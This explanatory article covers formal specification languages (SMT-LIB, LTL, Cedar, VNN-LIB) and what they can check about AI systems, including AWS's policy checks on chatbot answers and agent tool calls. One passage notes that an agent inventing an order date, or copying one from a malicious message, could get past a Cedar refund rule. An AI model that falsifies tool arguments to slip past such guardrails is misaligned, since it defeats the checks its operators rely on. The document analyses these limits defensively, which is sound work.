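# What formal specification languages can express about the safety of AI systems

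## What a formal specification is and what it can be about

A formal specification states a requirement on a system in a specification language, a notation with exact rules for which systems or behaviours meet the requirement. For example, `amount ≤ 100` has only one reading once readers know which number "amount" stands for, whereas two careful readers can disagree about whether the ordinary English rule "refunds must be reasonable" allows a refund of 90 dollars. Because the rules are exact, a program called a checker can decide, or try to decide, whether a system meets a specification. Engineers have used checkers on chips, network protocols and aircraft software for decades. Researchers now apply them to AI systems, including LLM agents, which are large language models that act by calling tools over several steps.

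A proof that code meets its specification leaves open whether the specification captures what its author meant, as Amster and Baker (2026) stress in *claimcheck*. This problem matters more now that language models write so much code. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study from IBM Research, treats code as something a model can regenerate at will and nobody needs to read line by line. People write and review the specification instead, so any mistake in it carries over into the product.

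Models also translate English into specifications, and they have often done it badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The survey covers work from as early as 2022, so current models probably do better. Amster and Baker's remedy is to have one model translate the specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, then have a second model judge whether the two English texts mean the same thing.

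What can a specification be about? Suppose an online shop uses an agent to issue refunds, and the owner wants four things:

- No refund is more than 100 dollars.
- No refund comes before approval.
- Two customers who differ only in name get the same treatment.
- The supervisor can always cancel.

These four requirements look alike in English, but they differ in how much of the system's behaviour a checker has to examine. A checker can detect a refund of 150 dollars by looking at a single moment. Detecting a refund before approval requires looking at the order of events within a run, and detecting unequal treatment requires comparing two runs. No record of past events can establish whether the supervisor had the power to cancel, because that requirement concerns what the supervisor could have done.

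### The refund cap: formulas and solvers

The smallest piece of a formal requirement is an atomic predicate, a true-or-false test such as `amount ≤ 100` or `approved`. Larger formulas join atomic predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Quantifiers extend a formula to a whole collection, as in "for every refund r, the amount of r is at most 100" or "there is a supervisor who approved r".

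The standard tool for formulas of this sort is an SMT solver. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", where a theory fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤. The solver searches for values that make a formula true, or shows that there are none. Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, begin their tutorial with a puzzle about ages. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. With a and b for their present ages, the puzzle takes two lines:

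```
a + 10 = 2 × b
b + 22 = 2 × a
```

The solver prints `sat`, short for "satisfiable", and the values a = 18, b = 14. The SMT-LIB (2026) standard, which most solvers follow, allows two other answers, `unsat` and `unknown`. `unsat` means the solver has established that no values work. `unknown` means the search was inconclusive, perhaps because the solver ran out of time or memory, so it does not count as a pass.

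Checking a requirement means turning the question round. Instead of asking whether the requirement can hold, one asks the solver for a case in which it fails. Say the agent refunds the price of an item plus shipping, in whole dollars, with the price capped at 90 and shipping at 15. The query is then:

```
price ≤ 90 and shipping ≤ 15
price + shipping > 100
```

The answer is `sat`. For example, with price = 90 and shipping = 11, the rules allow a refund of 101 dollars. Lowering the shipping cap to 10 changes the answer to `unsat`, which means that every refund the rules allow stays within the limit, including those no tester would have thought to try.

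The guarantee does not cover the meaning of predicates that no theory defines, such as `rude(message)`, and this limit matters a great deal for AI. Barrett and colleagues call such symbols uninterpreted, and the solver can give them any meaning consistent with the rest of the formula. It can deduce that if the agent never sends rude messages, and message 7 is rude, then the agent did not send message 7. The premise that message 7 is rude has to come from outside the solver.

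### Approval before refund: runs and temporal logic

"No refund comes before approval" needs a description of a system that changes. The usual one is a state machine: a set of states, the permitted steps between them, and a record of which atomic predicates hold in which state. For the refund agent the states might be "request open", "approved", "refund paid" and "closed", with steps from each to the next and another straight from "request open" to "closed" for refusals. A trace is the sequence of states in one run. Here is a trace of five steps:

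| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | request arrives | agent looks up the order | supervisor approves | agent pays | case closes |
| `waiting` | true | true | false | false | false |
| `approved` | false | false | true | true | true |
| `refund` | false | false | false | true | false |

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds four operators to propositional logic. Each formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and its value at step 1 is its value for the whole trace.

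| Formula | True at step 1 if … | Value on this trace |
|---|---|---|
| next `waiting` | `waiting` holds at step 2 | true |
| always `waiting` | `waiting` holds at every step from 1 on | false, because of step 3 |
| eventually `refund` | `refund` holds at some step from 1 on | true, because of step 4 |
| `waiting` until `approved` | `approved` holds at some step, and `waiting` at every step before it | true, with `approved` at step 3 |
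| `waiting` until `refund` | `refund` holds at some step, and `waiting` at every step before it | false: `waiting` has stopped by step 3, before the refund |

Textbooks write the operators next, always, eventually and until as X, G, F and U. Next and until are enough to define the other two, since "eventually p" is the same as "true until p", and "always p" is the same as "not eventually not p". Operators can also be nested, as in "always (if `request` then eventually `reply`)", which applies the inner formula at every step, so each request needs a reply at that step or later. LTL has no built-in numbers and measures time in steps, not seconds. The related signal temporal logic (STL) puts time limits on the operators and applies them to measured quantities such as speed.

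LTL is defined over infinite traces. One way to handle a run that stops is to repeat its last state forever, which would make "next `approved`" true at step 5. Dantas and colleagues, who study the finite plans of LLM agents, instead use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. In LTLf, "next `approved`" is false at step 5 because there is no next step.

The approval rule now looks easy to write: `(not refund) until approved`. On the five-step trace it is true. But it is a stricter rule than the English one, because "until" also requires that approval come at some point. Suppose a supervisor rightly refuses a fraudulent claim and the agent never pays it. Nothing has gone wrong, and yet the formula is false. The repair is to add an alternative:

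```
((not refund) until approved) or (always not refund)
```

The formula still has another gap if the log covers several claims. The first approval satisfies it permanently, so every later refund passes whether or not anyone approved it. Closing that gap takes a separate formula for each claim, or a quantifier over claims. Specifications usually go wrong this way in practice. The formula is precise and the checker evaluates it correctly, but it doesn't express the intended requirement.

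Checking the rule for the whole system requires considering every trace that the state machine allows. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) defines a trace property as the set T of acceptable traces, and a system as the set S containing one trace for each possible run. The system satisfies the property when every trace in S is also in T.

### Safety and liveness

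The faulty version of the approval rule combined two requirements, that no refund come early and that approval come eventually. The first is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. In Leslie Lamport's informal description from 1977, a safety property rules out some "bad thing" and a liveness property requires some "good thing". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definitions that the field still uses. Let P be a set of infinite traces, and let αβ be a finite beginning α followed by an infinite continuation β.

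- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite beginning α there is some β with αβ in P.

A violation of a safety property is visible after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. If the agent pays without approval at step 2, the run violates the property however it continues. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps. A thousand steps without a reply do not violate "a reply eventually comes", because the reply could come at step 1,001.

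A monitor that watches a running agent can catch a violation of a safety property at the step where it happens, but it can never catch a violation of a liveness property while the run is still going. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, a violation of "a reply comes within ten steps" is clear once the ten steps are over. For most real services, people probably wanted the deadline anyway.

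Safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. For example, "every paid claim is an approved claim" holds at the start because no claims have been paid, and every step preserves it provided that the payment step requires approval. An invariant can change much less than the program around it. When *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* added scheduled and recurring transfers to its model of an online bank, the transfer operation grew substantially, but the central invariant and its proof did not. A liveness proof instead needs a measure of progress that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of customers ahead in the queue.

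Alpern and Schneider also proved that every trace property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, `(not refund) until approved` combines the safety property "no refund comes before approval" with the liveness property "approval eventually comes". Their general proof uses topology, but there is a short direct argument. The safety part of a property P contains every trace whose finite beginnings can all be extended to a trace in P. The liveness part contains every trace in P and every trace outside the safety part. The traces in both parts are then exactly the traces in P.

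The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation that falls in it. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in the second part. If none does, then every continuation falls outside the safety part, and so is in the second part by definition.

The formal distinction between safety and liveness properties has nothing to do with harm. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include first-come-first-served, where the "bad thing" is serving a later request before an earlier one. The requirement that every caller with chest pain eventually reaches a doctor protects lives, but it is a liveness property. It helps to keep "safety property" for the formal notion and to use "safety requirement" for anything people want an AI system to do or avoid so that it does no harm.

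Writing on AI agents often blurs the distinction between safety and liveness properties. Dantas and colleagues define a safety property of a plan as any formula of LTL or of two related logics, so "the customer eventually gets a refund" would count as one. This is harmless as shorthand, but it can mislead someone deciding what a runtime monitor can catch.

### Equal treatment and the power to cancel

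Alpern and Schneider's theorem covers every requirement that a trace meets or fails by itself, which excludes equal treatment. Suppose Ann and Bob file identical claims, and the shop pays Ann but not Bob. Each log is acceptable alone, since the shop might have a policy of paying such claims or of refusing them, but the two logs together violate equal treatment. Such a requirement is a hyperproperty, a condition on the set of a system's traces. LTL cannot express it because an LTL formula describes one trace at a time.

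LTL also cannot express the supervisor's power to cancel, for a different reason. The owner wants the supervisor to have, at every point, some course of action that stops the refund, whatever the agent does. The formula "eventually `cancel`" would instead require a cancellation, which may never be needed. A log in which nobody cancels is consistent with both a working cancel button and a disconnected one. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has operators that express exactly this kind of power, for one party or for a group acting together.

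The words "whatever the agent does" require an outcome to be guaranteed, not just possible. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) describes a user stuck in the error state of a computer system. A second party can add a way out, but the user may still stay, so the second party has no strategy that guarantees the user's departure. Similarly, if an agent can ignore a supervisor's cancel order, cancellation is possible but the supervisor cannot force it.

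### What "more expressive" means, and what it costs

Each of these requirements needed a language that could express something the previous language could not. Catta and colleagues give the standard definitions for comparing what languages can express. Two formulas, possibly from different languages, are equivalent if they are true of exactly the same systems. Language B is at least as expressive as language A if every formula of A has an equivalent in B. It is strictly more expressive if, in addition, some formula of B has no equivalent in A. The two languages are incomparable if each has a formula with no equivalent in the other. An equivalent formula counts however long it is.

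LTL is strictly more expressive than the same logic without its temporal operators. Every formula of the smaller language is also an LTL formula, but the LTL formula "eventually `refund`" has no equivalent in the smaller language. Suppose two traces begin in the same state, and a refund occurs later in one and never in the other. A formula with no temporal operators depends only on the first state, so it has the same value on both traces, while "eventually `refund`" is true only of the first trace. To prove that a language cannot express a requirement, one usually finds two systems that satisfy the same formulas of the language, only one of which meets the requirement.

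Two languages that look quite different can be equally expressive. Chalupa and colleagues recount the classic result that LTL is as expressive as a logic with no temporal operators, only quantifiers over points in time and the relation "earlier than". In that logic, `(not refund) until approved` becomes "there is a time j at which `approved` holds, and `refund` does not hold at any time earlier than j". LTL cannot express some simple patterns, such as "an audit takes place at every second step, whatever happens in between". QPTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over true-or-false variables, can express this pattern.

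Greater expressiveness tends to make checking slower and, past some point, impossible to automate fully. A checker must handle every formula in its language, so adding formulas can make its worst case harder but never easier, while a checker for a small language can exploit regularities that a larger language lacks. SMT-LIB gives the example of arithmetic on real numbers, where solvers can be made progressively faster as the language shrinks from formulas with quantifiers to formulas without them, then to linear inequalities, and then to comparisons between two variables. Some languages are rich enough to describe the run of any computer program. A checker that always answered correctly for such a language could tell whether any given program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The checking problem for such a language is therefore undecidable, meaning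 that no algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time.

For SMT solvers, Barrett and colleagues describe where the boundaries lie:

| Kind of formula | Example | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of whole or real numbers | price + shipping ≤ 100 | yes |
| Products of real numbers | price × exchange rate ≤ 100 | yes, but the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the size of the formula |
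| Products of whole numbers | quantity × price ≤ 100 | no |
| Quantifiers over uninterpreted functions | for every employee e, the approver of e's refund is not e | no |

Decidability depends on more than expressiveness. As the two middle rows show, the same kind of formula is decidable over the real numbers and undecidable over the whole numbers. QPTL is more expressive than LTL and still decidable. A kind of formula is undecidable when no algorithm can settle every formula of that kind. Solvers therefore rely on heuristics for these formulas and return `unknown` for some, though they normally settle easy ones, such as quantity × price ≤ 100, at once.

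## Checking a chatbot's answers against a written policy

Automated Reasoning checks is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced its general release and recommended it for regulated industries. The customer uploads a document, such as an HR handbook, and a language model turns it into variables and rules. An SMT solver then tests each answer against the rules. Like the refund cap, every rule describes a single situation, so the service shows how much can be checked in a language that cannot express time.

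### A language with four types of variable

A variable in this language is true-or-false (`bool`), a whole number (`int`), a decimal number (`real`), or one value from a fixed list. Rules use a subset of SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before the things it applies to. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule about parental leave:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
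```

One rule, in English, is that a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible. A policy consists of such rules, their variables and fixed lists, and AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinition* allows up to 1,500 rules and 600 variables. The rules have no quantifiers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper on the service by AWS researchers An, Bayless and colleagues, argues that policy documents rarely need complicated quantifiers because companies write these documents for people to read.

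Much of a typical handbook can be expressed this way. Eligibility rules are if-then statements, and thresholds are comparisons. Mutually exclusive categories can go in a fixed list, so if `leaveType` must be either PARENTAL or MEDICAL, the solver can infer that one leave can't be both. Categories that overlap should be separate true-or-false variables, because if `customerType` must be either VETERAN or TEACHER, a veteran who teaches contradicts the policy.

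### From question to verdict

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. Language models translate the exchange into premises and a claim:

```
premises: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18
claim:    eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

Several models each produce a translation independently, and a solver compares the results, so two translations that differ only in wording count as the same. The confidence score is the share of translations that support a given reading. In the setup An and colleagues describe, all three models must agree by default. If they don't, the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and shows the competing readings.

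Once the translation passes, the verdict depends on how the policy, the premises and the claim relate:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IMPOSSIBLE | the policy and premises contradict each other, or the premises contradict themselves | the employee claims to be both full-time and not full-time |
| INVALID | the policy and premises imply that the claim is false | full-time, 18 months, and the chatbot says no |
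| VALID | the policy and premises imply the claim | full-time, 18 months, and the chatbot says yes |
| SATISFIABLE | the policy and premises leave the claim open | 18 months, no mention of full-time work, and the chatbot says yes |

As with the refund cap, the solver looks for counterexamples. If it finds a case where the policy and premises hold but the claim is false, the answer can't be VALID. If it finds a case where they hold and the claim is true, the answer can't be INVALID. The service has to test for IMPOSSIBLE first. If the premises are contradictory, no case satisfies them, so both searches would return `unsat` and the same answer would count as both VALID and INVALID.

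Now suppose the employee has only 3 months' service and the chatbot still says yes. One would expect INVALID, but under the rule above the verdict is SATISFIABLE. The rule lists conditions that are enough for eligibility and leaves everyone else's eligibility open. Excluding them takes a second rule:

```
(=> eligibleForParentalLeave
    (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))
```

A handbook that grants leave "after a year" almost certainly means both rules, but a translator can easily write only one. The difference matters because the service only reports its findings and doesn't block answers, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. The company's application determines what happens next, and one option AWS suggests for SATISFIABLE is to send the answer with a caveat, so the wrong "yes" could still reach the employee.

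The solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues describe a park where a senior's low-season ticket costs $35.75 after a 40% discount, a $10 fee and tax. A visitor with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, approved this answer when the researchers asked them to judge it. But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. Using them cuts the discount to 25%, but a visitor who buys 15 credits pays about $35.34 in total, so $35.40 is enough. The solver found this case and returned SATISFIABLE.

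### Putting history into a variable

A company might add the rule "no second parental leave within twelve months of the first". This concerns two events and the time between them, and the language has no operator that refers to an earlier moment. Each variable has one value. The usual solution is to add variables that summarise the past:

```
(=> (and hasTakenLeave (< monthsSinceLastLeave 12))
    (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
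```

`hasTakenLeave` is there because no natural number of months fits someone who has never taken leave, and a value of 0 would bar every new parent.

The new rule also clashes with the old one. A full-time employee with 18 months' service who returned from leave 5 months ago is eligible under the first rule and ineligible under the second, so any answer about this employee is IMPOSSIBLE. The author has to write the exception into the first rule too. An and colleagues found a similar clash in Ryanair's refund policy. Automatic translation produced one rule denying refunds to passengers who missed a flight that operated, and another granting refunds to passengers denied boarding. The policy listed the exceptions separately from the general rule.

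With the exception in place, the original answer about 18 months' service is SATISFIABLE rather than VALID until someone supplies the employee's leave history. Ordinary code might calculate the required number from HR records by finding the latest leave and subtracting the dates, or a language model might work it out from a remark like "I came back in March". Either way, the solver takes the number as given, so its guarantee doesn't cover the calculation.

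`tenureMonths` already works like this, since length of service summarizes someone's employment history. The practice is reasonable for one or two well-understood quantities but becomes awkward with more rules, because "at most three leaves in ten years" needs a different summary from "twelve months apart". The author could instead give each leave its own date variable and have the solver subtract the dates, but only up to a fixed number of leaves. A rule that covers every pair of leaves, however many there are, needs a quantifier.

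Rules that depend on time are also hard to translate. An and colleagues list "implicit temporal scoping" as a cause of incorrect translations. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which applies SMT solvers to requirements for medical devices, leaves temporal languages to future work.

### What VALID leaves out

AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If the policy accepts doctor's notes and has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be VALID. The service would probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts of the text that it could not translate, but an application that reads only the verdict would miss this.

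The language can express the missing variable, `noteIsGenuine`, but this particular policy doesn't declare it. AWS describes a similar case in which a policy approved leave for an employee with 8 months' service, although the handbook required a year. The extracted rule mentioned only full-time work, and the fix was to add a variable for years of service.

If a language lacks the construct needed to express a requirement, such as "Every two leaves are at least twelve months apart", no new rule in that language can supply it. The policy's author must either compute the answer elsewhere or switch to a more expressive language.

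A translation can be wrong even when the language and the variables are adequate. A model might turn "2 years" into `tenureMonths = 2`, or turn "at least a year" into `(> tenureMonths 12)`, which excludes someone with exactly 12 months. Clearer variable descriptions help with the first mistake, but someone has to compare the rule with the handbook to find the second.

Adding a variable doesn't guarantee that it gets the right value. `noteIsGenuine` is easy to set if a student says the note is fake, but most students with fake notes wouldn't say so. The same problem arises with any true-or-false variable that depends on a judgement, such as whether a case counts as "hardship". AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* sensibly advises authors to avoid vague or subjective criteria in the source document, but some safety requirements consist almost entirely of such criteria.

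### How often the translation is right

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy", most recently in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The nearest figure from An and colleagues is a "soundness" of 99.4%, which is not accuracy in the ordinary sense. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, using policies that no human had corrected, and compared the service with a panel of three language-model judges that approved an answer only when all three agreed:

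| | Automated Reasoning checks | Three language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | 169 (14.9%) | 366 (32.4%) |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | 10 | 30 |
| Approvals that were right | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Soundness | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| All decisions that were right | 42.4% | 52.9% |

Soundness here is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request gets a wrong approval, and that it can revise unapproved answers or pass them to staff. That is a fair reason to report soundness, but someone reading an approved answer wants to know how often approvals are right, and about 1 in 18 was wrong. The service's advantage over the judges comes mostly from approving less than half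 as many answers.

Having people correct the policy seems to help a lot. In a test of 62 cases on Ryanair's policy, several hours of corrections cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The researchers had kept about a third of the cases aside during the corrections.

No outside group appears to have published a measurement of the service, and the test set isn't public. The closest independent evidence concerns other formal languages. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and Elbaum, 2026) translated driving laws into LTLf and captured the necessary temporal meaning in 83.9% of sections. LTLf is a harder target than if-then rules, so this result is weak evidence about AWS's error rate. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, still calls checking the meaning of translations an open challenge.

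Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, since models can share a misreading. All ten wrong approvals in the table had passed the three-model agreement test. In *Safe Autoformalization*, also from AWS, Acar and Goldweber (2026) asked experts to judge translations of 20 cloud-security requirements into formulas. In 25% of cases, the most common translation was unsafe, meaning it allowed something the requirement forbade.

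Their alternative uses a solver to sort candidate formulas by strictness. For the requirement that all requests to a payment service be authenticated, one candidate demands certificates from both sides, and a looser one accepts any valid credential. The researchers start with a strict candidate that meets the requirement and ask a language model whether the extra cases allowed by the next looser one would still meet it. They stop when the answer is no. Only a mistaken "yes" is dangerous, because a mistaken "no" leaves the policy stricter than necessary. The method was safe in all 20 cases, but among 152 further requirements, the researchers manually inspected only the suspicious results and confirmed 3 unsafe choices.

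### Cedar and the control of tool calls

Much of the translation problem disappears when the thing to check is already structured data. Cedar is an open-source language for deciding who may do what in an application, which Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe in detail. AWS also uses it to control AI agents, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced that service in March 2026. A gateway intercepts each tool call and evaluates it against the policies before the tool receives it. For the refund agent, a policy might be:

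```
permit(principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount <= 100 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what the action affects, and the context holds further data. Cedar denies anything that no `permit` policy allows, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. The amount arrives as a number, so no language model has to interpret it when Cedar makes a decision. A language model is involved only if the author drafts the policy in English.

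Cedar's designers left out features that would have made policies hard to analyse. Cedar has no general loops, no stored state that a policy can change, and no general quantifiers over sets. A policy can test whether a set contains the port number 8000, but it can't require every port number in a request to be at least 8000. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed allowing this. The developers accepted the proposal in November 2023, then rejected it in May 2024 after finding that even a revised version was not analysable.

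Cedar lets teams belong to other teams, and an analysis must assume that no team contains itself. Stating that assumption for all teams would also require a quantifier and make the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues instead state it only for the finite set of users, teams and other objects that the policy's expressions refer to, and prove that this is enough.

A solver can compare whole policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount policy that excludes limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition, so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the analysis reports the new policy as more permissive, even though the added condition looks like a tightening. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs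 for five such analyses and reports solving times under 40 milliseconds. It also reports possible authoring mistakes in 3 of 8 example applications.

Rego, a rival to Cedar, can express more, but Cutler and colleagues point out that equivalence is undecidable for the family of languages it belongs to. Cedar limits whole numbers to 64 bits, so arithmetic on them stays decidable. Automated Reasoning checks instead allows products of whole-number variables of any size, which makes its checking problem undecidable, and it returns TOO_COMPLEX when the solver can't handle a problem.

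Cedar evaluates each request separately, and identical requests with identical data always get the same decision. An agent with a limit of 100 dollars per refund can therefore pay 100 dollars fifty times. To cap the daily total, the application must keep a running sum and supply it with each request, as with `monthsSinceLastLeave`. If two requests arrive before the application updates the sum, both may pass. The rule "no refund before approval" works the same way, with the application supplying a variable `approved`. Cedar can then enforce a safety property of the whole run by checking one request at a time, provided the application keeps `approved` correct. Other policy languages let rules refer directly to the history of tool calls.

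It also matters who supplies the data. AWS distinguishes between facts in a signed identity token, which the language model can't alter, and the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes. A policy in the same article forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but reads that date from the tool call's arguments. An agent that invents a recent date, or copies one from a malicious message, would get past the rule. Having the application look up the order date in its own records is safer.

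## Rules about the outputs of a collision-avoidance network

Automated Reasoning checks and Cedar examine what passes in and out of a language model, without analyzing the model's internal calculation. A solver can analyze that calculation directly in a small neural network. Because the calculation is fixed once training ends, the solver can determine whether a rule holds for every possible input.

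The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice for each kind of encounter in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked an experimental replacement made of 45 small networks, which need less than three megabytes in total.

### Five inputs and five scores

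Each network takes five numbers:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Two more values, the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The advice has five possible values, and the designers chose nine times between 0 and 100 seconds, which gives 45 combinations. Each call deals with a single moment, so the surrounding software has to store the previous advice, much as an application has to keep `approved` up to date for Cedar.

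The outputs are scores for five advisories, "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

The network has 300 nodes in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An SMT solver can represent these steps with sums and "if … then" conditions, so the network can be written as the same kind of formula as the refund cap.

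Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | In the same encounters, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | held on 1 network, failed on 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | held on 42 |
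| 4 | The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | held on 42 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | held on 1 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | held on 1 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | timed out on 1 |
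| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | failed on 1 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | held on 1 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | held on 1 |

The failures of property 2 came from a problem with the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. Checking property 8 did expose a fault in the network, whose advice for one input disagreed with the original table.

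Each of the ten properties requires the scores to compare in a certain way if the inputs lie in certain ranges. None of them refers to a collision. One call of the network can't show whether two aircraft that follow its advice will stay apart, because that depends on how they move afterwards.

### One property, in feet and in network units

Property 3 needs exact numbers for "straight ahead" and "approaching". Katz and colleagues put the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the aircraft's nose. Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π means exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

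Property 3 covers headings slightly to one side of head-on but leaves out their mirror images. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the property doesn't cover it.

Vehicle is a specification language designed for neural networks, and its tutorial uses this property as the main example. Slightly condensed, the property looks like this:

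```
headOn x =
  1500  <= x ! distance <= 1800 and
  -0.06 <= x ! angle    <= 0.06 and
  x ! heading       >= 3.10 and
  x ! ownSpeed      >= 980  and
  x ! intruderSpeed >= 960

@property
property3 = forall x .
  validInput x and headOn x =>
    not (minimalScore clearOfConflict x)
```

`x ! distance` picks the distance out of the list of inputs, and `validInput` keeps each input within its permitted range. `minimalScore` is true when one piece of advice scores strictly lower than all the others, so a tie for lowest doesn't violate the property.

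The tutorial's comments give the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second, but the numbers come from Katz and colleagues, who used feet. At 980 metres per second, the aircraft would fly at almost three times the speed of sound. The mistake does no harm here because comments don't affect the check, but the type checker couldn't have caught it, since every input is just a real number.

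The network doesn't take feet or radians either. Like most networks, it expects inputs that someone has shifted and scaled to similar sizes. Vehicle lets the author define this conversion as part of the specification. The tutorial's version subtracts a typical value from each input and divides by the width of its range, which turns the limits of property 3 into these, rounded to six decimals:

| Input | Physical range | Subtract | Divide by | Range for the network |
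|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance | 1,500 to 1,800 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.303531 to −0.298553 |
| angle | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | 6.283184 | −0.009549 to 0.009549 |
| heading | 3.10 to 3.141592 | 0 | 6.283184 | 0.493380 to 0.5 |
| own speed | 980 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,200 | 0.275 to 0.458333 |
| intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

People understand the requirement in physical units, but the solver works in the network's units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call the gap between these two descriptions the "embedding gap". A full argument has three steps. It shows that the network meets the converted requirement, uses that to show that the network and its conversion together meet the physical requirement, and uses that in turn to show that the surrounding system meets its own requirement. Solvers are good at the first step, but the conversion is often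 done in a script that nobody checks.

The own-speed row shows how the scaling can go wrong. The tutorial sets the minimum speed to 0, but the speeds in Katz and colleagues' properties start at 100. If the people who trained the networks divided by 1,100 instead of 1,200, then 980 feet per second should become 0.3. The range in the table would then represent speeds from 952.5 to about 1,154 feet per second, so a proof would miss the fastest encounters, and the solver would not report an error with either divisor.

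### A query is a search for one bad input

Most solvers for neural networks read VNN-LIB, a standard format modelled on SMT-LIB. After a line that gives the version number, property 3 looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network acasXu
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -0.303531) (<= X[0] -0.298553)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.009549) (<= X[1] 0.009549)))
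(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.493380)  (<= X[2] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 0.275)     (<= X[3] 0.458333)))
(assert (and (>= X[4] 0.3)       (<= X[4] 0.5)))
(assert (and (< Y[0] Y[1]) (< Y[0] Y[2])
             (< Y[0] Y[3]) (< Y[0] Y[4])))
```

The last assertion makes Y[0], the score for "clear of conflict", the lowest, which property 3 forbids. As with the refund cap, the solver looks for a case in which the requirement fails. Property 3 has the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(x)", but a VNN-LIB query can only test whether some input makes all the assertions true. The query therefore combines P with the opposite of Q, and `unsat` means that the property holds.

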